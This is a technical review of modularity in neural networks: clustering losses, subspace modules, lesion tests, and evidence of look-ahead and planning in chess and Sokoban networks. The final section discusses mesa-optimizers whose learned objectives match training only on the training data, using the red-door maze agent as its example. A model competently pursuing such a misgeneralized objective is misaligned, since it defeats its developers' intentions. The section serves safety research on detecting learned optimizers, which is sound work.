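*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) measured how much weight runs between clusters in ordinary networks. With two clusters in a CIFAR-10 classifier, about 60 percent of the weight was inside the clusters, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the later paper, Golechha and colleagues found the same share in Pythia-70m. With four clusters, Pythia-70m's share was 24 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected by chance.

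Both papers add a term to the loss that rewards weight inside clusters. The 2024 formula adds up the weights with their signs, so connections of 0.5 and −0.5 between clusters would cancel out. The 2025 formula avoids this by squaring the weights. The later experiments also assign neurons to clusters arbitrarily, in equal blocks, because starting from groups that an algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage.

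Two epochs of further training with the loss raised the share inside four clusters of Pythia-70m from 24 to 97 percent. Golechha and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It solved the task completely even though no weights connected its clusters. Its embeddings had nearly the same frequency pattern that earlier work had found in ordinary networks, which suggests that it used the same algorithm. A large change in structure may therefore leave the computation mostly unchanged.

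The two papers disagree about function. To test the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the researchers kept one cluster and switched off the others, and then did the reverse. Some clusters could recognize a class almost on their own. One was both sufficient and necessary for trucks, for example. The 2024 paper concluded that the clusters specialized in different classes. The 2025 paper ran the same test on ordinary networks, and arbitrary groups of neurons there specialized too, so its abstract reports no more task specialization than usual. The clusters in the trained networks did have preferred classes, but the training had not caused this. (The researchers report more than 95 percent accuracy on every class, far above what such a small network would normally reach on new images, so these results probably describe training images.)

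The results for language models give no better support. In a version of Gemma trained on chemistry questions, neither modular nor ordinary groups specialized in particular kinds of question, and the modular model performed worse. The GPT-2 results can't settle the question because the 2025 paper interprets them in two opposite ways. The main text concludes that, for most predictions, only one or two of the four modules can make the prediction alone, while an appendix concludes that three often can.

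Both papers report that modular networks have smaller circuits. For each class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections it didn't need and counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, circuits in ordinary networks had 61 percent more parameters on average than those in modular networks. Golechha and colleagues argue that this reflects a reorganization and not just fewer connections, because the connections they penalized make up only 0.37 percent of the network. But the circuits in the 2024 paper contained at most about 1 percent of the parameters, so losing that many connections could still make a noticeable difference. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but circuits can be smaller without each cluster having its own job.

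### Training for separate functions

More recent methods target activity or individual weights instead of the total weight between clusters. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* penalizes the information that two groups of neurons share. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, make groups compete to process each image. They also retest the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues. Shi and colleagues use the L1 penalty on weights.

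| Method and task | Measure of specialization | Ordinary training | With the method | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less shared information, two-bit memory | How differently the groups correlate with the two outputs (0 to 1) | 0.072 | 0.623 | No significant change in error |
| Competition, 100 ImageNet classes | Information about the class in which group is most active (at most 1.39) | 0.036 | 0.649 | Accuracy 58.8% to 57.8% |
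| Clusterability loss, 100 ImageNet classes | The same | 0.036 | 0.049 | Accuracy 58.8% to 57.7% |
| L1 penalty, five arithmetic rules | Concentration of important weights on one rule, deepest hidden block | 0.277 | 0.883 | Measured only relative to the penalized network |

**Shared information.** In the memory task, a recurrent network has to remember two independent on-off states. If each half of the network stores one state, the halves share no information. If both halves store both states, they share two bits. The researchers estimated the shared information with a helper network T, which receives the activity of both halves, either from the same moment or from moments paired at random. The estimate is

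I = mean[T(real pairs)] − log(mean[e^T(random pairs)]).

The helper network learns to make this number as large as possible, and the main network learns to do its task while keeping the number small. All 20 networks trained with this penalty learned the task, as did all 20 ordinary networks trained without it. In the ordinary networks, most neurons responded to both states, so no regrouping of the neurons would have separated the two functions cleanly.

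A network can also satisfy the penalty without any division of labor. In half the runs, the recurrent weights did not divide clearly. In one representative case, one half of the network handled both states while the other half was almost disconnected and mostly produced noise. This arrangement satisfies the penalty because noise shares no information with the working half's activity. It resembles the idle islands that gave some of Filan and colleagues' networks an n-cut near zero.

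Rossigneux and Haroun divide a layer of 512 neurons into four competing groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest overall activity passes its output on. An extra loss term rewards a clear winner on each image and equal use of the groups across many images. Without the reward for equal use, one group could win every time, leaving the network with about a quarter of the layer. The loss term doesn't use class labels, yet classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

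The ordinary network's four groups were arbitrary blocks of neurons, which helps explain its low information score. A search for better groups might have found more specialization. Lesions give a different ranking from the information score. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most of its images, removed the groups one at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

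| Layer and training | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second layer, clusterability loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third layer, clusterability loss | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

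In the second layer, competition raised the information score eighteenfold but barely changed the difference between a group's own classes and the rest. The clusterability loss did the reverse, perhaps partly because the most active group isn't always the most important one. The comparison is also uneven, because the clustered networks concentrated most classes in one or two of the four groups, while competition spread them evenly. Competition did better on both measures only in the third layer. Even there, removing a group lowered performance on other classes by about nine points, so the jobs were not fully separate.

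Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same extra loss but kept all the groups active. The most active group still revealed a lot about the class, but the groups worked poorly on their own. Activity can therefore look specialized even when each group depends on the others.

**Sparse weights.** An L1 penalty doesn't specify groups in advance. In the networks of Shi and colleagues, the weights for different arithmetic rules separated mainly in the deeper layers, while the first layer stayed mostly shared. The task probably contributed to this pattern, because each rule had its own output neurons, and weights close to the output have fewer routes to the other rules' neurons. The penalty's effect on overall accuracy is hard to judge, because the main measure divides the accuracy of an extracted part by that of the network it came from. If the penalty reduced both by the same proportion,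 the ratio wouldn't change.

Their strongest evidence comes from using the extracted parts outside their original setting. One of the five rules was a(a + b). The researchers fed a and b to the part for addition, then passed its result, together with a, to the part for multiplication. With a strong enough L1 penalty, this combination computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network, without retraining. Adding the results of the parts for a² and ab also worked. Combining parts worked without the penalty too, but the parts were much larger. The parts could therefore do their jobs without the rest of the network, although the researchers had to move the intermediate results between them. This fits the suggestion of Csordás and colleagues that routing is hard for networks to learn, not the operations themselves.

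### Inferring function from structure, and structure from function

Inferences from structure to function are safest when they rest on missing connections. If two subnetworks receive different digits and no connection joins them, neither can contain information about the other's digit, whatever they learn, unless the digits are correlated. But if both subnetworks receive both digits, even complete separation doesn't guarantee specialization, because each may learn to recognize both. An analyst therefore has to know what inputs each part receives as well as how the parts connect.

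Having few connections between parts is much weaker evidence that they do separate jobs than having none. The strength of the evidence depends on how much information the connections can carry compared with how much the task requires, and neither Q nor the n-cut measures this. Béna and Goodman's task required one bit, and dozens of connections were enough to spread both digits over both subnetworks.

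Inferring structure from function is also unreliable. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* reports a second experiment, in which recurrent networks learned to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. Q for the correlations between neurons was about 0.38 with or without an L2 penalty on the weights. Q for the recurrent weights was 0.088 with the penalty and only 0.013 without it. The two groups of neurons had clearly distinct activity in both cases, but without the penalty the weights showed almost no division between them.

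A task with separable parts seems to influence the weights somewhat, but in experiments by Filan and colleagues it didn't produce parts that an analyst could easily isolate. They trained fully connected networks on images of two digits side by side. Some networks had to name the class that both digits shared. Others had to add two unrelated digits, a task Hod and colleagues also used, where processing each half separately would be useful. Networks trained on sums divided more cleanly relative to their shuffled copies, but their absolute n-cut was no lower. In small convolutional networks that received the two images in separate channels, the sum task improved both scores somewhat.

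When structure and function do match, both may have the same cause. An L1 penalty, for example, can remove unnecessary connections and also concentrate the remaining ones on particular tasks. A clean division of the weights might then be a good sign of specialization among networks trained with such a penalty, but it would be weaker evidence in a network trained without one. A network trained directly to score high on this division, like those of Golechha and colleagues, can do so without becoming any more specialized.

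## Modules as subspaces rather than sets of neurons

Functions may occupy separate subspaces of a network's activity even if no grouping of neurons can separate them. Researchers have to change coordinates to find or remove such a module.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several unrelated features or tasks. Such neurons are common in the prefrontal cortex and in many artificial networks. They can hide modules, as in the earlier example of two neurons that hold a + b and a − b. More generally, suppose task A depends on a quantity a, task B depends on an unrelated quantity b, and the neurons have the activities

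h₁ = a cos θ + b sin θ and h₂ = b cos θ − a sin θ.

If θ is 0°, the first neuron holds a and the second holds b. At 45°, both neurons hold equal amounts of each, so neither lesions nor recordings of single neurons show any difference between A and B. But h₁ cos θ − h₂ sin θ equals a at every angle, so the two quantities remain equally separable even when the angle makes the neurons look less specialized.

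Superposition is a different kind of sharing, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart. Removing one feature's direction then also removes a quarter of the signal for each of the other two. No change of coordinates can prevent this, because two neurons allow only two independent directions.

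Finding mixed neurons therefore doesn't settle whether a network is modular. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, distinguish three possibilities. In explicit modularity, each context has its own neurons. In implicit modularity, each context has its own subspace, as if an explicitly modular network had been rotated. In an unstructured network, the variables mix nonlinearly and neither division exists. Johnston and Fusi trained small networks to classify the same stimuli by different rules in different contexts, just as a shopper might choose riper fruit to eat today than to eat later in the week.

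Explicit modules emerged mainly when the input represented each variable along its own direction. When the input already mixed the variables, the networks became implicitly modular or unstructured, depending on how many tasks they had to learn. Modular networks learned new contexts faster when these were related to the old ones, and unstructured networks learned unrelated ones faster. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the conclusion that unmixed inputs favor explicit modules from context-dependent tasks to complex behavior more generally.

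According to the theory in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), subnetworks in a ReLU network tend to share neurons because sharing speeds up learning. As a side effect, the neurons have mixed selectivity, although the learned features are still structured.

### Clusters that depend on the activation function

In 2019, a group of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 tasks modeled on animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. To compare a neuron's role in two tasks, they introduced the fractional task variance,

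FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B),

where Var_A is how much the neuron's activity varies across the stimuli of task A, and Var_B is the same for task B. The score is 1 if the activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. In the two-neuron example, if a and b vary equally, the neurons score cos 2θ and −cos 2θ. At 30° the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and at 45° both are 0, even though a and b are perfectly separable throughout.

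The neuroscientists grouped neurons by their variance across all 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters in one example network. Removing a cluster impaired tasks that needed the same kind of processing. Two tasks required attending to one stimulus type and ignoring the other. Each had its own group of neurons, and a third group served both. Removing a task's own group ruined only that task, while removing the shared group impaired every decision task.

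They then trained 256 networks with different settings. The most important setting was the activation function, the fixed nonlinearity φ that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. More than 80 percent of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. The tanh function keeps activity between −1 and 1. About 80 percent of the networks with tanh, or with a version of it that sets negative values to zero, had only two clusters, the minimum the algorithm allowed. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

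In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied similar networks trained on 15 tasks. They looked for fixed points, which are states where the network would stay if its input did not change. A ring of fixed points, for example, lets a network remember a direction, because each direction has its own fixed point on the ring. The researchers call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

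To test whether two tasks shared a motif, they gradually changed the input that specifies the task from one to the other and traced the fixed points along the way. If a fixed point moved smoothly without vanishing or changing its stability, they concluded that both tasks used it. Tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring, and tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points. Even much larger networks trained without noise shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the sharing. A network that had already learned the necessary motifs could learn a new task quickly by adjusting only the weights from that task's rule input.

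By contrast, the double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues learned the same operation twice. This may be because the two sums had separate input and output neurons, while the tasks that Driscoll and colleagues used shared the neurons for stimuli and responses. There is also some evidence of reuse in brains. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) reports that mice reuse subspaces specialized for processing stimuli and for memory.

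In softplus networks, clusters of neurons implemented the motifs. Removing the cluster for delayed responses, for instance, impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Driscoll and colleagues argue that tanh networks have similar clusters that are not aligned with individual neurons. In their explanation, a network keeps motifs from interfering by placing them in perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity without negative values can be perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. If negative values are possible, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular although both neurons take part in both. Neurons that can't be negative could still vary around a high baseline, but the training discouraged this by penalizing activity.

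The explanation seems incomplete, because the version of tanh without negative values also produced few clusters in the 2019 experiment. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) derive more exact conditions under which each neuron in a non-negative, energy-efficient network encodes a single variable. They argue that the range of the variables matters more than whether they are statistically independent.

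### Searching for separable subspaces

If tanh networks have modules that are merely rotated, removing the right subspace should produce a double dissociation where removing neurons does not. Saha and colleagues tested this by learning a change of coordinates. They multiply the list of a layer's activities, h, by a square matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res).

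The first two blocks are the subspaces for functions A and B. The third is the residual subspace, which keeps everything else so that the transformation loses no information. The method removes A by setting z_A to zero and converting the result back to neuron activities with the inverse matrix Q⁻¹. In recurrent networks, it does this at every time step.

They compare three kinds of matrix, from strictest to most flexible:

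- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each subspace is a set of neurons.
- A rotation can point the new axes in any direction but keeps them at right angles. It solves the two-neuron example at any angle θ.
- A bounded invertible map can also tilt the axes toward one another and stretch them. The bound applies to the condition number, which is the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

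Every permutation is also a rotation in this broad sense, and every rotation is an invertible map with a condition number of 1.

Some quantities can be separated only along non-perpendicular axes. Suppose a points along (1, 0) and b along (0.6, 0.8), so the two neurons' activations are h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b. With perpendicular axes, removing a's direction sets h₁ to zero, which also deletes the 0.6b. An invertible map can calculate a as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and subtract it from h₁, leaving 0.6b and 0.8b. This map has a condition number of 2.

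For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimize

L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λR.

Here y_A and y_B are the correct outputs for the two tasks, L is the error, and R enforces the limits on the type of matrix, with strength λ. This loss rewards each subspace for containing enough information to do its own task. It doesn't penalize information about the other task, so training could succeed without separating the information for the two tasks. Testing for separation requires removing the subspaces on new trials.

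The double dissociation index summarizes the result of these removals:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

The intended losses of accuracy are s₁ and s₂, and the unintended losses on the other task are c₁ and c₂. The score is high only when the smaller intended loss is well above the larger unintended loss.

### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues first trained ten tanh networks to report either the motion or the color of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. The intact networks were 87.2 percent accurate on both tasks. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8 percent on motion and 83.6 percent on color. Removing the color subspace lowered it to 55.8 percent on color and 84.6 percent on motion. The intended losses are therefore 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended losses are 0.036 and 0.026. The DDI calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036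 = 0.278.

This score is higher than it looks because its maximum is only about 0.37. Each answer was a choice between two options, so a network that guesses is still right half the time. The maximum depends on the task, so scores for different tasks are not directly comparable.

Only invertible maps produced this result. Sets of neurons and rotations scored near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. With invertible maps, the score stopped rising at about 15 to 20 of the network's 256 dimensions. Removing the residual subspace lowered accuracy to about 72 percent on both motion and color, so the two functions also depended on activity outside the motion and color subspaces.

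Finding information in a direction doesn't prove that the network uses it. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal. It accounted for 77 percent of the variation in that signal, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The result for color was almost the same.

They then trained networks on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 experiment and compared two with no obvious processing in common. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Neurons in softplus networks had an average absolute FTV of 0.74, and 74 percent of them exceeded 0.5, the cutoff for counting as specialized. In tanh networks, the average was 0.39 and 30 percent exceeded the cutoff. The table gives the DDI for each way of dividing the activity.

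| Division of the activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a rotation was enough to reveal most of the separation that sets of neurons missed. The score for sets of neurons was 0.00 because removing the most specialized neurons did too much damage to the other task, and the index can't fall below zero. FTV measures how a neuron's activity varies rather than how much the network depends on that neuron.

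Small differences in the table mean little. With softplus, the invertible maps score worse than the rotations, but every rotation is also an allowed invertible map, so the search must have missed a better solution. Each reported score for invertible maps is also the highest across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried, which makes these scores somewhat optimistic.

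The separation did not extend to related tasks. Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with one that adds a second type of stimulus to ignore. Even the best invertible maps scored no higher than 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This is expected from the shared motifs found by Driscoll and colleagues, since all three tasks require comparing two stimuli. The evidence for hidden modules in these multitask networks therefore comes from one pair of very different tasks out of 55 possible pairs.

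*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five decision tasks. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular one for the fifth, in which the options appeared one after another and had to be remembered. Angles between subspaces are weaker evidence of separate functions than the effects of removing a subspace.

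### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces in pre-trained image models for content (the objects and layout) and style (the texture, colors and artistic rendering). They combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles to make 640,000 training images. For training, they paired each image with one of the same scene in another style and one of a different scene in the same style.

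The content loss for an image is

−log[exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ)],

where sim measures similarity, z and z⁺ are the content coordinates of the image and its content partner, z⁻ stands for the coordinates of the images it is compared with, and τ is a constant. Minimizing this loss pulls images with the same content together and pushes others apart. A matching loss does the same for style in the other subspace.

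The test used 100 new scenes in 100 new styles, so each image had 99 others with the same style and 99 with the same content. The style selectivity ratio is the share of an image's 99 nearest neighbors in the style subspace that have the same style as the image, divided by the share that do in the content subspace. Content selectivity works the same way with the roles reversed, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. The table compares Swin-Base, an image transformer, with ResNet-50.

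| Transformation | Swin-Base, style | Swin-Base, content | ResNet-50, style | ResNet-50, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Bounded invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Most other image models, including several convolutional ones, resembled Swin-Base. The ResNets were the main exception. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that linear maps can't easily separate. Content selectivity was also close to 1 in the ResNets, so the problem wasn't limited to style.

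A high ratio can result from a small denominator. Only about 1 percent of the test images share a given image's style, so if the content subspace were at chance, a style subspace in which 16 percent of the neighbors match in style would reach a ratio of 16. The ratio therefore measures how unequally the two subspaces represent style, not how well either one represents it.

For language models, the researchers separated meaning from sentence structure. They trained the maps on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases and on generated sentences that kept the originals' grammatical template but changed the words. They scored each subspace by subtracting the wrong subspace's retrieval accuracy from the right one's, then dividing by the right one's. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), when only the single nearest neighbor counted, a permutation scored 0 for both structure and meaning. A rotation scored 0.85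 for structure and 0.48 for meaning, and an invertible map scored 0.95 and 0.79. A score of 0.79 for meaning means that the structure subspace finds a paraphrase only about a fifth as often as the meaning subspace does. The meaning scores may partly reflect vocabulary, because paraphrases often share words.

All these vision and language results rest on retrieval, and none come from removing a subspace and measuring the model's behavior. They show that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, but not that the model depends on the resulting subspaces, since the motion networks showed that a direction can carry information without the network depending on it. Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace next, to see whether a model loses its ability to recognize objects but can still judge textures.

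### Could a flexible map create the separation?

A permutation of 256 neurons only assigns each neuron to one of three blocks, whereas an invertible map of the same activity has 65,536 adjustable numbers and might create the separation it is used to measure. This is a serious concern because tilted axes can separate almost any two sets of directions. If tasks A and B each use 15 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, the two sets almost certainly have no direction in common. Some invertible map will then place them in separate blocks, and removing one block will leave the other task's activity unchanged.

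The bound on the condition number limits this freedom. With two neurons, a condition number of 2 can separate directions 53° apart. A condition number of 10,000 could separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart, although even slight noise would usually obscure such a small difference. Condition numbers reached about 10,000 in some of the vision experiments. Saha and colleagues reply that the separation also appeared across a wide range of other values and subspace sizes.

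They also ran several controls:

- In the motion and color networks, they made 100 random maps per network with the same stretching factors as the learned map. The average DDI was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.
- They retrained the maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average DDI was 0.010.
- They shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base. Both selectivity ratios stayed close to 1.
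- They tried to separate an image's exact content from its category, using ten handwritten digits in 100 styles. The method failed, as it should, because the exact content determines the digit.

Retraining with shuffled answers is more informative than trying random maps, because it gives the search the same freedom to find a separation. The failures on related task pairs are also good evidence, since the tasks were real and the networks performed them well. Together, the controls make it unlikely that the method can separate whatever two functions a researcher chooses.

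The related pairs are also evidence against another explanation of the dissociations, that removing a subspace might erase the network's record of which task it was doing. Each task had its own rule input, which stayed on throughout a trial, so erasing this record could disable one task even if both used the same machinery. The related tasks also had separate rule inputs, but they did not dissociate.

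None of these controls uses an untrained network, so they don't show how much of the separation comes from learning. The motion and color signals entered the network through separate inputs, and images in the same painting style share colors and textures that even random weights might preserve. For image models, the researchers could repeat the retrieval test with random weights, as Lepori and colleagues did with their mask analysis. In the recurrent experiments, Saha and colleagues also saved the version of each map that scored best during training on an approximate measure of selective damage, so they partly chose the maps for the property they later tested.

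### What a subspace module lacks

Unlike a module made of neurons, a subspace module usually can't have few connections to the rest of the network. Suppose a recurrent network stores two quantities, a and b, and keeps 0.9 of a and 0.1 of b from one time step to the next, with no influence between them. If each quantity has its own neuron, the two neurons have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to themselves and no connection to each other. If the quantities are instead stored along directions rotated 45° from the neurons' axes, each neuron has a weight of 0.5 to itself and 0.4 (ignoring the sign) to the other. The two computations are as independent as before, but the neurons are now strongly connected in the weight graph. Clustering the weights of such a network would miss the modules, however good the algorithm.

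The rotation also raises the sum of the absolute weights from 1.0 to 1.8, so an L1 penalty like the one Shi and colleagues used would favor the version with separate neurons.

A subspace module also lacks a nonlinearity of its own. Every neuron applies its activation function to the whole mixture it receives, so two quantities that are separate before this step may not be separate after it. For example, if two tanh neurons receive a + b and a − b, the average of their outputs can serve as an estimate of a. When a is 1 and b is 0, the estimate is 0.76. If b rises to 2, the estimate falls to 0.12, although a has not changed. For small signals, tanh is nearly linear, so the interference almost disappears. It also disappears if b is always zero while the network uses a. Lesion experiments that run one task at a time can therefore find a clean double dissociation between subspaces that would interfere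 if both tasks ran together. The motion and color networks are a better test in this respect, because they received both signals at once.

Subspace modules also have practical disadvantages. As Saha and colleagues note, if a function has its own neurons, later parts of the network that use it can connect to just a few neurons. To read from a subspace, those later parts may need input from every neuron in the layer. Damage to a few neurons will also affect every function whose subspace includes them.

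Even when no single neuron is specialized, researchers can remove or edit a subspace module if they know the map that defines it. They have to learn that map from examples of the functions they want to separate, whereas parameter decomposition looks for separable directions in the weights without a list of tasks. Saha and colleagues separated two functions at a time and leave open whether the method can divide a layer's activity among many functions at once.

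## What the measurements say about where an optimizer could sit

Measures of modularity can help safety researchers find a part of a network that searches for plans, but only when combined with evidence about what the network computes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

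The mesa-objective may match the training objective only on the training data. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If its mesa-objective is to reach red things, it will competently head for the wrong objects in a maze with blue doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the network itself, and they warn against picturing it as a subagent inside the network. Whether a network performs search is therefore a separate question from whether a single separable part does the searching, and from whether clustering, lesions or masks would find that part. A network might search with all its weights, or have a distinct search process that no grouping of neurons reveals.

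### What a localized optimizer would need

An optimizer confined to one part of a network should have four properties, each of which corresponds to an existing measure.

| Property | How to test it | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cohesion | n-cut or Q of the weight graph, compared with randomized copies | Misses parts that are subspaces rather than sets of neurons |
| Narrow interface | Share of a cluster's weight that leads outside | A few connections can carry a lot of information |
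| Selective loss when removed | Lesions, ideally with a double dissociation | Backups can hide the loss |
| Reuse across situations | Running the weight mask for one situation on another | A mask can keep a shortcut and drop the general procedure |

The interface may be narrow in only one direction. A chess planner has to output just one move, which takes about five bits if there are 30 legal moves, but it needs information about the whole board.

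Reuse is also part of the argument for expecting search in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training process that can spend a total amount P of optimization on an environment with N situations, each requiring different behavior. Building a search procedure that contributes x to every situation costs f(x). Training divides the rest of P among the situations, so each one receives

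(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 400 and f(x) is x². With 2 situations, the best x is 1, which raises the total per situation only from 200 to 200.5. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, which raises the total per situation from 20 to 25. Search therefore helps more in diverse environments.

This formula counts the search procedure only once. If the network had to learn a separate copy for every situation, the total would be P/N − f(x) + x, and the best x would be 0.5 regardless of the number of situations. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned the same addition twice when the numbers arrived at different inputs, so we can't safely assume that a network would learn only one copy of the search procedure. A single copy is more plausible when all situations use the same inputs and outputs.

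### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each, and its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. The researchers tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

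To find where the network represents future moves, they replaced its activity at one square in one layer with its activity for a slightly altered position. The square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than expected. In layer 10, replacing the activity there lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, the most important other square had an average effect of 0.55.

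Head 12 in layer 12 often carries this information back to the destination of the immediate move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing the single weight between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

The look-ahead also involves other heads. Jenner and colleagues identified 78, spread through all 15 layers, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked information leaving the future square through the heads for the relevant piece. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. These heads probably have simpler functions as well, so removing them entirely would damage more than look-ahead.

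Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect, which suggests that the lesions disrupted a specific mechanism. However, all these comparisons used puzzles that require look-ahead. Showing a dissociation would also require testing the same lesion on positions that the network can judge without looking ahead, and finding that it doesn't impair play there.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and left open whether the network compares several lines, as search requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 positions with two about equally good moves. Disturbing the network's activity at the square of a later move in one line often made the network favor the other line. We would expect this result if the network weighed alternatives, although Cruz acknowledges that it could also come from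 sophisticated pattern matching.

The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether the network reuses mechanisms. Head 12 in layer 12 also matters for the player's third and fourth moves in a sequence, so the network applies one mechanism at several distances into the future, but mainly when the opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved. Another head is more active when checkmate is not near, and for some types of position no single head matters much.

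The network can play the wrong move even when its look-ahead works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead operated in these puzzles much as it did in solved ones, but the late layers shifted toward safer moves. Steering the network's activity against this preference recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. An analyst who predicted the network's move from the result of its look-ahead would have been wrong in these positions.

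### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine a type of recurrent convolutional network that learns the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the rules. It has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activity at a square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The classifiers worked about equally well in all three layers. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

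Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by adding the classifiers' directions to its activity to make it take a longer route than usual. Steering the agent's own path worked in 90 to 99 percent of test levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random directions. Steering a box's path worked in 56 to 81 percent, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random directions. The plans therefore affect behavior, but this doesn't show whether anyone could remove the planner and leave the rest of the network intact.

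Having a plan is also different from searching for one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) count a process as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the best. They found a plan that predicted box movements about 50 steps ahead, but no representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

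After examining the weights, an overlapping team concluded instead that the network is a mesa-optimizer (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They found that individual channels represent movement in particular directions, and that the weights between these path channels extend a route square by square. Obstacles add negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In reaching their conclusion, the researchers compare the strength of activity in these channels to an estimate of value.

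That conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents". The network forms competing partial plans and keeps one of them. But it selects short routes because they reach the target first, not because it scores them higher, so at least part of its objective exists only in how the search runs.

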